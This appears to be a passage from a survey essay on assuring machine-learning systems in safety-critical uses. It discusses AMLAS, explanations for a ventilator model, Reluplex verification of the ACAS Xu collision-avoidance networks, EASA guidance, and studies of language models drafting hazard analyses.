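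In the requirements stage, developers turn those needs into measurable requirements. "Identify pedestrians at the crossing" might become a rule that the box the model draws around a person may be at most 10% too large in any dimension. For cancer screening, the requirement might set detection and false alarm rates, taking into account how well human experts do. Hawkins and colleagues note that society has often left an accountable professional to interpret what risk is tolerable. Once a model takes over part of the decision, domain experts and developers have to settle this in advance. The experts can then review the requirements and judge whether a model that met them would be safe in use.

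The data stage covers whether the examples are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Experts often supply the labels, and how they settle disagreements can affect the model's accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which a model made 30% fewer errors after three retinal specialists resolved their differences by adjudication instead of majority vote. If developers have altered scans to imitate patients lying in different positions, a clinician can check whether a random sample is credible.

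During model learning, developers train several candidate models, choose one and record why. They can compare a model's performance with that of experts, as in a project where eight specialists classified the same eye cases as the model. Accuracy alone is not enough to choose a model, because classifying an urgent case as one for observation is worse than classifying a semi-urgent case that way.

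In the verification stage, people who did not develop the model look for realistic ways to make it fail, using data the developers have never seen. They may also try to prove formally that it behaves correctly for every input in a given range. If safety depends on users understanding the model, experts judge its explanations too. For example, a team could show clinicians a diagnostic system's map of the eye without its diagnosis, to see whether they can interpret the map.

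Finally, engineers install the model in the full system, test it in realistic scenarios and monitor whether their assumptions still hold. In one example from the guidance, clinicians use an eye-disease system for six months but make every diagnosis themselves, so they can override any advice that seems unsafe.

AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements given to the model are correct, so the safety case for the wider system has to justify them. For the ventilator model, that safety case would have to show that a prediction about the next hour is what an intensive care team needs.

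### Explanations before deployment and at the bedside

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes global explanations, which describe a whole model, from local ones, which describe a single prediction. A regulator deciding whether to approve the ventilator model needs a global explanation, such as the average ranking, while a clinician deciding whether to extubate a patient now needs a local one.

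A clinician cannot tell from the average ranking whether today's prediction depends on a faulty sensor, so the ranking cannot replace explanations at the bedside. Those explanations cannot replace the ranking either, because a few sensible ones give a regulator little evidence about the patients whom nobody has examined. A reviewer can spend days with the literature before deployment, but a clinician may have only minutes, and experiments show that clinicians under far less pressure often miss a model's errors.

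Jia and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals could help a clinician see what would have to change before a patient is ready, and she would then make a plan from her own knowledge. The team had not tried this in a hospital. One risk is that the changes that would alter the model's prediction may not be the ones that would make extubation safe. For example, all three versions of the woman's record lower the end-of-breath pressure from 10 to 5. A clinician can do that by changing a setting, and the model's score might fall, but the patient's lungs would be no healthier.

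McDermid and colleagues add that these explanations describe a model's behaviour without justifying it. If a clinician asks why sedation counts for so much, part of the answer lies in choices people made during development, such as leaving out failed extubations, and those people have to defend their choices.

### Does a plausible ranking make the model safe?

A model can be dangerous even when experts find every important feature plausible, because a ranking of feature importance may not show whether each feature moves the prediction in the right direction. In the pneumonia model, asthma would have looked reasonable in such a ranking, since only the direction of its effect was wrong.

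The ventilator model's top features, sedation and ventilator mode, may also reflect clinicians' own preparations for extubation. Clinicians choose the mode, and they tend to lighten sedation when they already think a patient is nearly ready. If the network is detecting these preparations, it would predict extubation very well in past records but add little for a clinician who is still undecided. If staff began to wait for the model before preparing patients, it might keep advising them to continue ventilation. Jia and colleagues do not test for this. Both features are clinically relevant, so a reviewer who checked only for relevance would not find the problem.

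Reviewers can also overlook errors in the model that match errors in their own training. The clinicians whose decisions fill the database probably learned to wean patients by criteria much like those on the checklist. A model that imitates them will produce a ranking that looks right to other clinicians with the same training, even where the usual practice is mistaken. The engineers who bury subsea cables tested their shared beliefs against measured loads, but the reviewers here compared the model only with their own expectations and published criteria.

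The team also examined few cases, looking at influential training patients for one test patient and counterfactuals for another record. Suppose a model fails dangerously on a kind of patient who makes up 1% of admissions. The probability that $n$ randomly chosen records include no such patient is $0.99^n$, which is 99% for one record, about 61% for 50, and below 5% only from about 300. The reviewers would also have to recognise the failure when they saw it.

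### The reply that review is one strand among several

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but insufficient without other evidence, and they do not infer safety from plausibility alone. They also discuss the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that post hoc explanations must be wrong, since a completely faithful explanation could replace the model. They reply that an explanation gives clinicians something to judge, and that clinicians must make that judgement themselves.

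This is a fair defence, but how much the review adds depends on how often it would reject an unsafe model. Suppose half of all models that reach review are safe, and reviewers approve 95% of the safe ones and 70% of the unsafe ones. Approval then raises the probability that a model is safe from 50% to only about 58%. Passing three such checks raises it to 71% if their errors are independent, but it stays at 58% if the checks always agree because they miss the same faults. These rates are invented, and Jia and colleagues do not estimate the real ones.

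In the ventilator study, the accuracy figures, the ranking and the analysis of training patients all rely on the same database. If its records reflect clinicians' preparations more than patients' readiness, all three could make the model look better than it is. A clinical trial would provide more independent evidence because it would measure what happens to patients.

The National Academies likewise give explanations a limited role, comparing them to a programmer's debugging tools and warning that they take a great deal of labour. They want engineers to use explanations to look for shortcuts, but also to change image backgrounds and irrelevant inputs and see whether the predictions change. A separate team should set its own data requirements for verification and validation. Some assumptions cannot be checked before deployment, such as whether the unfamiliar cases used in testing resemble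 those the system will later encounter.

Supporters of the ventilator model could add that it only advises and a clinician decides. The National Academies describe relying on a responsible practitioner as "generally inconsistent with many safety-critical system approaches", in which developers must demonstrate safety beforehand without counting on a person to intervene. AMLAS, however, lets developers count human oversight if they allow for its weaknesses. For the ventilator model, they would need to measure how often clinicians follow advice to extubate a patient who is not ready.

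## An aircraft collision-avoidance network checked against rules written by experts

The clinicians who reviewed the ventilator model had no complete rule to check it against. For some other problems, experts can write down part of what a model must do. A program called a solver can then check whether the model meets those requirements for every input in a defined range, including untested ones. This method, called formal verification, is the strongest alternative to having experts judge outputs one at a time. Engineers can use the resulting proof in a safety case as evidence for one narrow claim.

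### The networks and the table they approximate

The best-known test case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Engineers calculated the best advice for a huge number of encounters and stored it in a lookup table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes up over 2 GB, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 neural networks to approximate the table in less than 3 MB.

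The system uses seven facts about an encounter:

- the distance to the intruder, $\rho$
- the intruder's direction from the aircraft's nose, $\theta$
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, $\psi$
- the aircraft's speed, $v_{\text{own}}$
- the intruder's speed, $v_{\text{int}}$
- the time until the two are no longer safely separated in height, $\tau$
- the previous advisory

The system has one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of $\tau$, so each network needs only the first five facts as inputs. Each network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

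*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulated encounters. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argue that no number of simulations is enough for a network, because its inputs vary continuously and it could fail between the encounters tested.

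### A rule in words and symbols

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have. Property 3 is that if the intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the property covers every input for which

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960,$$

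and requires that

$$s_{\text{clear}} > \min(s_{\text{weak left}},\, s_{\text{weak right}},\, s_{\text{strong left}},\, s_{\text{strong right}}),$$

where each $s$ is an advisory's score. The solver searches for a violation, which here means an input in this range for which no turn scores lower than "clear of conflict". If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

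### How Reluplex searches every input

The networks consist mainly of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without these units, a network would be a set of linear equations, which a standard method called simplex can handle. A solver could treat each unit as either on or off and check every combination, but 300 units have $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is too many to check.

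Reluplex avoids most of these cases. To see how, take a network with one input $x$ and two units, whose output is

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x).$$

Suppose $x$ can be anything from $-1$ to $1$, and experts require $y$ to stay below 1.5. Reluplex gives each unit two variables, $b$ for what goes in and $f$ for what comes out. The network then becomes

$$b_1 = x, \qquad b_2 = -x, \qquad y = f_1 + f_2,$$

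together with the rule that each $f$ equals $\max(0, b)$. Reluplex lets units break this rule temporarily and repairs them as it goes.

It starts with every variable at zero and looks for a violation, so it raises $y$ to 1.5 and $f_1$ to 1.5 to match. The first unit now breaks the rule, because $b_1$ is still zero. Raising $b_1$ to 1.5 repairs the unit but makes $x$ 1.5, which is out of range. Bringing $x$ back to 1 breaks the unit again. After several failed repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases:

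- If $x \ge 0$, then $f_1 = x$ and $f_2 = 0$, so $y = x$, which is at most 1.
- If $x \le 0$, then $f_1 = 0$ and $f_2 = -x$, so $y = -x$, which is also at most 1.

The output cannot reach 1.5 in either case, so the property holds for all the infinitely many values of $x$ in the range.

If the experts had required $y$ to stay below 0.5, the repairs would have succeeded. Reluplex would have set $y$, $f_1$, $b_1$ and $x$ to 0.5. That makes $b_2$ equal to $-0.5$, so $f_2$ is correctly zero. All the constraints then hold, so $x = 0.5$ is a counterexample that Reluplex would have found without splitting.

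On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues had Reluplex split a unit only after repairing it five times. They also used the known limits on each variable to narrow the limits on others, which often showed that a unit had to be on, or had to be off. After Reluplex had split about 10% of the units, this narrowing often determined the state of all the rest.

Reluplex rounds its numbers because exact arithmetic would have been too slow, and rounding errors can make its proofs wrong. Katz and colleagues monitored the error and corrected it when it grew, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

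### What the solver found

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | Proved |
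| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| 10. Distant intruder after "strong left": "clear" | 1 | Proved |

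The proofs for property 1 took more than four and a half days of computing. The search for a counterexample to property 8 took about 11 hours and found an input for which the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes in the inputs could alter the advisory. At one of the five points they examined, a change of 0.05 could, but they proved that a change of 0.025 could not. They left others to decide how much stability is enough, since the acceptable limit may differ between encounters.

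### Choosing the rules and their limits

The usefulness of a proof depends on the property it establishes. In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. An aircraft that started a strong turn at once would move sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. The proof rules out absurd advice, but the network would need to advise a turn much earlier to prevent a collision at these speeds.

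The limits also leave gaps that are easy to miss. Headings run from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, so $\psi \ge 3.10$ includes an intruder whose heading is 2 degrees to one side of head-on but excludes one whose heading is 2 degrees to the other. Property 4 requires $\psi$ to be exactly zero, so it covers only intruders on a parallel course. A pilot or an air traffic specialist would probably want both ranges widened. But wider ranges tend to be harder to check, and Reluplex timed out on property 7, which covered almost every possible encounter.

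Some limits on which networks a property covers reflect sound judgement about flying. Katz and colleagues excluded three networks from properties 3 and 4. All three handle encounters in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would stay safely separated vertically for at least a minute. In these encounters, an intruder straight ahead may be far above or below, so "clear of conflict" can be the right advice.

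The ten properties do not include avoiding a collision, which depends on a whole sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed this sequence in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They found the prototype unsafe even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight. A network can therefore pass most of its individual checks and still lead to a collision.

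### When a rule and the table disagree

Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks, and Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate "clear" as the worst choice even when the intruder is far away. The solver found real violations, but people decided the rule was too strict.

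In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked the properties against the tables themselves. They converted each of the five tables, one per previous advisory, into a compact diagram of yes-or-no tests that always gives the same advisory as the table. Properties 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 held for every table, but properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 failed for some. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the tables or the experts' rules should count as the correct description of the system.

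Boniol and colleagues' evidence for a conflict is weaker than it first appears. Katz and colleagues wrote properties 5 and 7 for encounters in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and both properties hold in the table for that advisory. They fail only after other advisories, to which the original rules did not apply. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which the diagrams do not store, so Boniol and colleagues must have checked them in some altered form. Property 8 holds for the relevant table, which supports the view that the network was at fault there.

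An engineer who reads the rule "if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn" could easily assume it applies whatever the previous advisory was, but the tables do not always follow it. Only someone who understands collision avoidance can judge whether the tables are wrong in those cases or the rule is too broad.

The diagrams may also make a neural network unnecessary for this problem. They shrink each table from 944 MB to less than 3 MB, and unlike the networks they reproduce every advisory exactly. Boniol and colleagues found that five of the networks matched the tables' advisories in only 57% to 70% of the states that call for a turn. This is hard to reconcile with the good results in simulation unless many of the differences are harmless, such as a weak turn in place of a strong one. The diagrams cannot yet handle encounters with several intruders,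 because the system has to combine scores in those encounters and the diagrams leave the scores out.

### Asking an expert about each counterexample

The developers could judge the counterexample to property 8 by looking it up in the table. Most learned models have no such table, so a person has to decide what the right answer would have been. Liu and Liu (2021), in *Data Efficient Human Intention Prediction*, made this decision part of training. Their method, iterative adversarial data augmentation (IADA), is for robots that work beside people and must predict what those people will do next.

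For a training example $x_0$, a solver looks for the closest input that changes the network's answer:

$$\min_{x'} \|x_0 - x'\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_0 - x'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ f(x') \ne f(x_0).$$

Here $f$ is the network, and $\|x_0 - x'\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single input. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the search close to the original example.

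Suppose $x_0$ records the path of a worker's wrist as he reaches for a part, and the solver finds a slightly different path that the network labels "assembling". An expert looks at the new path and decides which action it shows. If the worker is still reaching, the network is wrong, and Liu and Liu call the path a true adversary. If he is assembling, the network's label is correct, and the path is a false adversary. Both kinds go into the training data with the expert's label. True adversaries make the network more stable, and false ones help it learn where one action ends and another begins.

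To save the expert's time, the method sends her only the counterexamples that lie more than a set distance from the original example. Closer ones keep the original's label. Some of those labels may be wrong, so the method discards them before each new round and searches for more counterexamples only around examples with trusted labels.

Liu and Liu tested IADA on two tasks. In one, the network predicted what a person assembling Lego was doing from a third of a second of wrist movements. In the other, it judged from a camera image whether a person wanted a robot to hand over a tool. They compared IADA with ordinary training and with a method that makes a network stable around its training examples without consulting an expert.

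| Training method | Correct, assembly | Correct, handover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.6% | 86.5% |
| Stability without an expert | 84.0% | 87.7% |
| IADA | 92.0% | 90.9% |

These results are from the end of training. On the assembly task, ordinary training peaked at 85.9% and then got worse, so stopping at the peak would have reduced IADA's lead from 10 points to about 6.

A result in Liu (2023), *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, suggests that the expert's labels matter. When another method trained on counterexamples but kept their original labels, its accuracy on the assembly task fell to 58.5%. Liu attributes this mainly to wrong labels. A small change to a wrist's path can change what the person is doing, whereas changing a few pixels rarely changes what a picture shows.

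IADA assumes that the expert always knows the right label. That assumption can be risky, as the radiologists and physicians who accepted wrong suggestions show, although an IADA expert judges counterexamples to correct the network and doesn't have to decide about a patient under time pressure. The method also took much more computing time and human effort than ordinary training. Nobody has shown that it would work for aircraft, where labelling an encounter correctly may require simulating what happens next.

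### Why camera images are harder

The five inputs to an ACAS Xu network each mean something to a pilot, so an engineer can write a condition such as "the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" as a pair of inequalities. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, none of which means anything on its own, and nobody can write inequalities that are true of every image of a runway and false of all other images. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2022) concludes that complete verification is not feasible for images and video.

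Engineers can instead take a particular photograph and prove that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel changes by a small amount. A solver can prove that a network is stable around a few sampled images of pandas, but Liu notes that this does not show that it recognises all images of pandas, which is what people want to know. Liu suggests more practical properties, such as a limit on a network's error in locating an object when the camera moves or the lighting changes.

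Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose that experts instead state requirements by specifying the test data. For a self-driving car, experts might require that 40% of the test images show fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, and set a separate error limit for each. A domain expert can judge whether these conditions match the roads where the car will drive. The tests cover only a sample of cases, so this approach gives up the guarantee that makes formal verification attractive.

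Another approach replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark based on a controller that uses camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft. Its developers joined the controller to an image generator with four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, the angle of its nose to that line, and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. A solver can then check every combination of the four within a chosen range. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces glare on a wet taxiway, someone who knows airports has to notice that the proof doesn't cover that condition.

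Solvers have become much faster since 2017. The competition still includes 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, but solvers are now allowed only about two minutes per question on average. Reluplex needed nearly three hours per network to prove property 1, although on different hardware. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. A network's inclusion does not mean that any solver can handle it fully, and the questions about image networks mostly concern small changes to particular images.

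Developers also simplify some networks to make them easier to verify. The competition includes two vision transformers, a common modern design for image recognition, with only two or three layers each. Solvers have to prove that the networks' answers stay the same when no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range. Such a proof would be a real technical achievement, but the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, which is far too inaccurate for use in an aircraft.

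The solvers can be wrong too. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and two of its benchmarks exist to test the solvers themselves. The second-place entry was written with an AI coding tool over two months. An engineer who relies on a solver's proof needs evidence that the solver is sound, particularly if nobody has read all of its code.

### European aviation rules

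Mohseni and colleagues cite an early report on neural networks by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as one attempt to extend safety engineering to learned models. EASA developed its approach further in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper is non-binding guidance and covers both systems that assist people and systems that work in a team with them.

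The concept paper calls for learning assurance, meaning evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the model will work reliably throughout its stated operating conditions. Domain experts help define those conditions, much as they set the limits in the ACAS Xu properties. The paper treats explainability separately for different audiences. Engineers and accident investigators need to examine how the model behaves, while a pilot needs clear, relevant information about a result in time to use it.

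In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal would turn much of this guidance into detailed specifications, with accepted ways to meet them. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been writing a joint standard on how to develop and certify aviation products that use machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It was still a draft when EASA published its proposal.

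## Engineers reviewing hazard analyses drafted by language models

A solver can check only the rules that somebody has thought to write. Safety engineers find many of those rules through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could hurt people. The work is slow, and since 2023 researchers have tested whether language models can draft the analyses. An engineer who reviews such a draft is interpreting model output that is itself a safety document. If the document leaves out a hazard, designers may never build a safeguard against that hazard.

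### One brake command, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Like many older methods, it covers parts that could break, but it also covers accidents caused by dangerous interactions between parts that all work as designed.

Engineers begin by listing the losses they want to prevent, such as injury, and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss. Next they draw a diagram of which components control which others. For each control action in the diagram, they ask how it could be unsafe. Then they look for causes and write constraints that the design must satisfy.

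*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. For an automatic emergency brake, one control action is the command to apply the brakes:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | A pedestrian steps out and the car does not brake |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The car brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind |
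| Given at the wrong time | The car brakes too late to stop before the pedestrian |
| Given for the wrong duration | The car releases the brakes while it is still moving towards the pedestrian |

A car might brake too late at night because its radar detects a person but its camera does not, and the software waits until both do. A constraint might then require the controller to command full braking within 0.2 seconds of either sensor detecting a person in the car's path. This constraint would make the car brake more often for people who are not there, so the engineers also have to check it against the lorry example.

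The analysis grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions. Each of those can have four types of cause, which makes 320 scenarios to write and keep up to date.

### ChatGPT and the emergency brake

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to analyse an emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They compared the results with analyses of both systems that experts had already published. The study stopped at unsafe control actions and did not cover causes or constraints.

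The team varied how much the experts took part. In the first arrangement, the experts sent a single request and accepted the answer. In the second, they led ChatGPT through the analysis with five or six prompts but did not examine its answers. In the third, they studied each answer and applied their own knowledge before writing the next prompt.

With a single request, ChatGPT found some unsafe control actions that were not in the published analyses but missed some that were. Both arrangements that used several prompts found all the published unsafe control actions and additional ones. The experts who studied each answer got the best results but spent the most time.

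This is reasonable evidence against accepting ChatGPT's first answer. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT improves on experts, because nobody gave experts the same extra time to work without ChatGPT. The published analyses may also have been in ChatGPT's training data.

A second experiment compared prompts on 38 control actions in the electricity system. A prompt that spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action raised the share of correct answers by 9 percentage points compared with a plain question. But it produced 1.5 fewer correct answers per control action than a general prompt that told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert, so an engineer who looked only at the share of correct answers would choose the prompt that found fewer dangers.

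### Results from 2025 and 2026

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, which describe how a loss could happen. People familiar with STPA judged the answers.

| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 (78%) | 6 (12%) | 5 (10%) |
| Loss scenarios | 49 (98%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |

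The raters seem to have rated the loss scenarios generously. The prompt included hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios referred to them. One described a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data, which is of no use to an engineer working on wheel brakes. The raters still marked all 22 correct and useful. If none of the 22 counted, the share would fall from 98% to 54%. Raeisdanaei and colleagues call the study preliminary and don't report how many hazards GPT-4o missed or how often the raters agreed.

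Other researchers have found more errors. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. It also cites a test of four models on HAZOP, a method common in chemical plants, in which only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Models can also misapply the analysis method. In the workshop slides *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), ChatGPT had the STPA handbook but, when asked for a satellite's hazards, listed malfunctioning parts.

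The largest recent study concerns a different method, required by ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. Engineers describe a dangerous event and rate how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. A lookup table converts these ratings into a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest, or into "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

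*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on cases from a set of 3,000 that certified engineers had analysed for real projects. Every case involved a car that accelerated or applied torque when it should not have, but the road, weather, speed and traffic varied. Another language model graded the written answers, and its grades correlated closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180.

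With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models were nearly perfect at naming who was at risk. They were far worse at describing how the event would unfold, with a best score of 0.20 out of 1 for matching the experts' account. Wu and colleagues write that models generally perform well at generating hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with that score. For the safety level, the best result was 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally.

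Most worryingly, the models underrated dangerous cases more often when asked to write out their reasoning first. With worked examples alone, they assigned "QM" to 14.9% of the cases that engineers had rated A, B or C. When they also wrote out their reasoning, this rose to 41.0%, so a reviewer would see a longer argument but, on average, a worse rating of the dangerous cases. The same change raised one model's overall accuracy from 23.7% to 53.3%, probably because "QM" is a common answer in the data.

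Two engineers reviewed each reference answer and agreed on about 90% of them, and a senior colleague settled the rest. This figure probably overstates how well engineers agree, because both were reviewing answers that a workshop had already produced. The STPA studies provide even less evidence on agreement. Qi and colleagues had two independent expert teams check their results but give no rate of agreement. Without one, the hazards judged correct may be correct only in the opinion of the people who judged them.

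### Why omissions are harder to find than false hazards

A reviewer can check a false hazard in the draft against what she knows. One of the first five unsafe control actions GPT-4o listed for the wheel brakes linked a failure to engage the automatic brakes to aircraft flying too close together. Anyone who knows that wheel brakes have no effect in flight can reject that link in seconds. To find a hazard the draft omits, the reviewer has to redo part of the original analysis, because nothing in the draft prompts her to think of it.

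A false hazard wastes time and may lead to an unnecessary safeguard, but an omitted hazard can remain in the design until somebody is hurt.

STPA makes some omissions visible because analysts must address four ways each control action could be unsafe. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that creates an empty slot for each pairing of a control action with one of these four ways. A language model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. But the model also lists the control actions, and the tool creates no slots for any it omits. One entry can also hide several dangers. "Brakes too late" fills a slot even if the analysis covers pedestrians but not a cyclist on a wet road. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

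In the study of cars, Wu and colleagues identified omitted context of this kind as one of the main failures. They could detect it because they had the engineers' answers. The models' task was also easier than a new analysis would be, because the prompt named the malfunction.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly may turn up more hazards, but also more false ones. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) reports that the share of correct answers fell steadily as its method added queries. The method then uses further queries to remove false answers. If this filter discards a real hazard, the analysis has another omission that the reviewer cannot see.

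### Measuring what reviewers miss

If an engineer and a model analyse the same brake separately, their lists can give a rough estimate of what both missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the engineer finds 40 real hazards and the model finds 30, of which 24 are also on her list. The model found 60% of her hazards. If it found 60% of all hazards, the total is

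$$\frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50.$$

Together the lists contain 46 different hazards, which leaves an estimated 4 missing from both. The true number is probably higher. The calculation assumes that hazards on one list are no more likely than others to be on the second, but engineers and language models are both likely to list well-known hazards and may both miss obscure ones.

The lists also have to be compared correctly, which is difficult because the same hazard can be described in many ways. An early version of the tool from Tetteh and colleagues reported total disagreement between models because they had used different names for the same controllers. A later version compared the words in each entry, but for most kinds of entry its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a method that compared meanings. In the example above, recognising only 12 of the 24 shared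 hazards would double the estimated total to 100. An engineer would therefore need to check the matches.

Seeding an analysis with faults tests the reviewers more directly. Researchers could take a finished analysis, delete ten real hazards, add ten false ones and count how many of each the reviewers find. The number of deleted hazards they restore would matter most. Studies have already used planted errors to measure how often physicians accept wrong advice. However, researchers can delete only hazards that somebody has already found, and reviewers who know about the test may search harder than usual.

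*Tuning the Stochastic Machine* (Andrikopoulos, 2026) proposes a related test for the model, in which an engineer sets it tasks designed to provoke a known error, with and without the instruction meant to prevent that error. The paper draws on experience with software systems and does not measure the effect.

The hazard analysis studies described here measured how good the drafts were, which does not show how good they would be after an engineer's review. None of the studies planted faults in the drafts to test whether reviewers would find them.

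### Who should accept the model's work

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating a model-written specification as a candidate until someone or something else has checked it. The checks would cover whether its statements follow the required format, whether they can all be true at once, whether each one traces back to a system requirement, and whether they match the system's observed behaviour. The paper is a research agenda and tests none of this. The checks would also work better on wrong statements than on missing ones, because a specification that never mentions late braking can still be consistent and traceable.

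In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, Wilke (2026) would require a professional engineer to review and sign off on a simulation. Wilke gave a group of language model agents a photograph of a steel bracket. They estimated its dimensions, built a computer model, ran seven analyses, concluded that the bracket would fail and proposed a redesign. This took 22 minutes and cost about a dollar.

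The agents also reviewed one another's work, but they all used the same language model and could share its mistakes. No reviewer could have found the bracket's true dimensions in the photograph. Wilke, acting as supervising engineer, measured the real bracket afterwards and recorded the errors in the agents' estimates. The paper demonstrates the process on this one bracket, with a single round of corrections. It does not test whether an engineer who only read the finished report would have caught the errors, so a signature adds little unless the engineer also checks the facts behind the simulation.

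*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company MSBAI. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine blocks any that break fixed limits, and validated physics software makes the final decision on whether the result is acceptable. People set the limits and can override the system.

In the company's own tests on unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the share of airflow simulations that converged rose from under 1% to 74%. Convergence means the calculation settled on an answer, which may still be wrong if the engineers described the problem incorrectly. Grosvenor and colleagues also outline a version for small nuclear reactors, but they have not demonstrated it as a working control system.

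Physics software can calculate whether a bracket will bend too far, but no comparable program can determine whether a list of hazards is complete. A rules engine cannot do this either, because it enforces only the limits that someone has written. External verification is therefore a good way to accept or reject calculations, but engineers still have to judge the hazard analysis that produces the limits, preferably with evidence that did not come from the model that drafted it.

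### Starting from a draft or from a blank page

Many products that contain machine learning never get a hazard analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) argues that language models could change this by reducing the time and expertise required, with people overseeing the critical steps. It is a position paper, but its argument is strong for a team that would otherwise do no analysis, since even an incomplete list of hazards may reveal a danger. However, such a team may have nobody who can recognise a false hazard.

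Models can also find what experts overlooked. When Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o which hazards could lead to which losses, it linked a bystander's unnecessary exposure to radiation with physical injury, a connection the STPA handbook had omitted.

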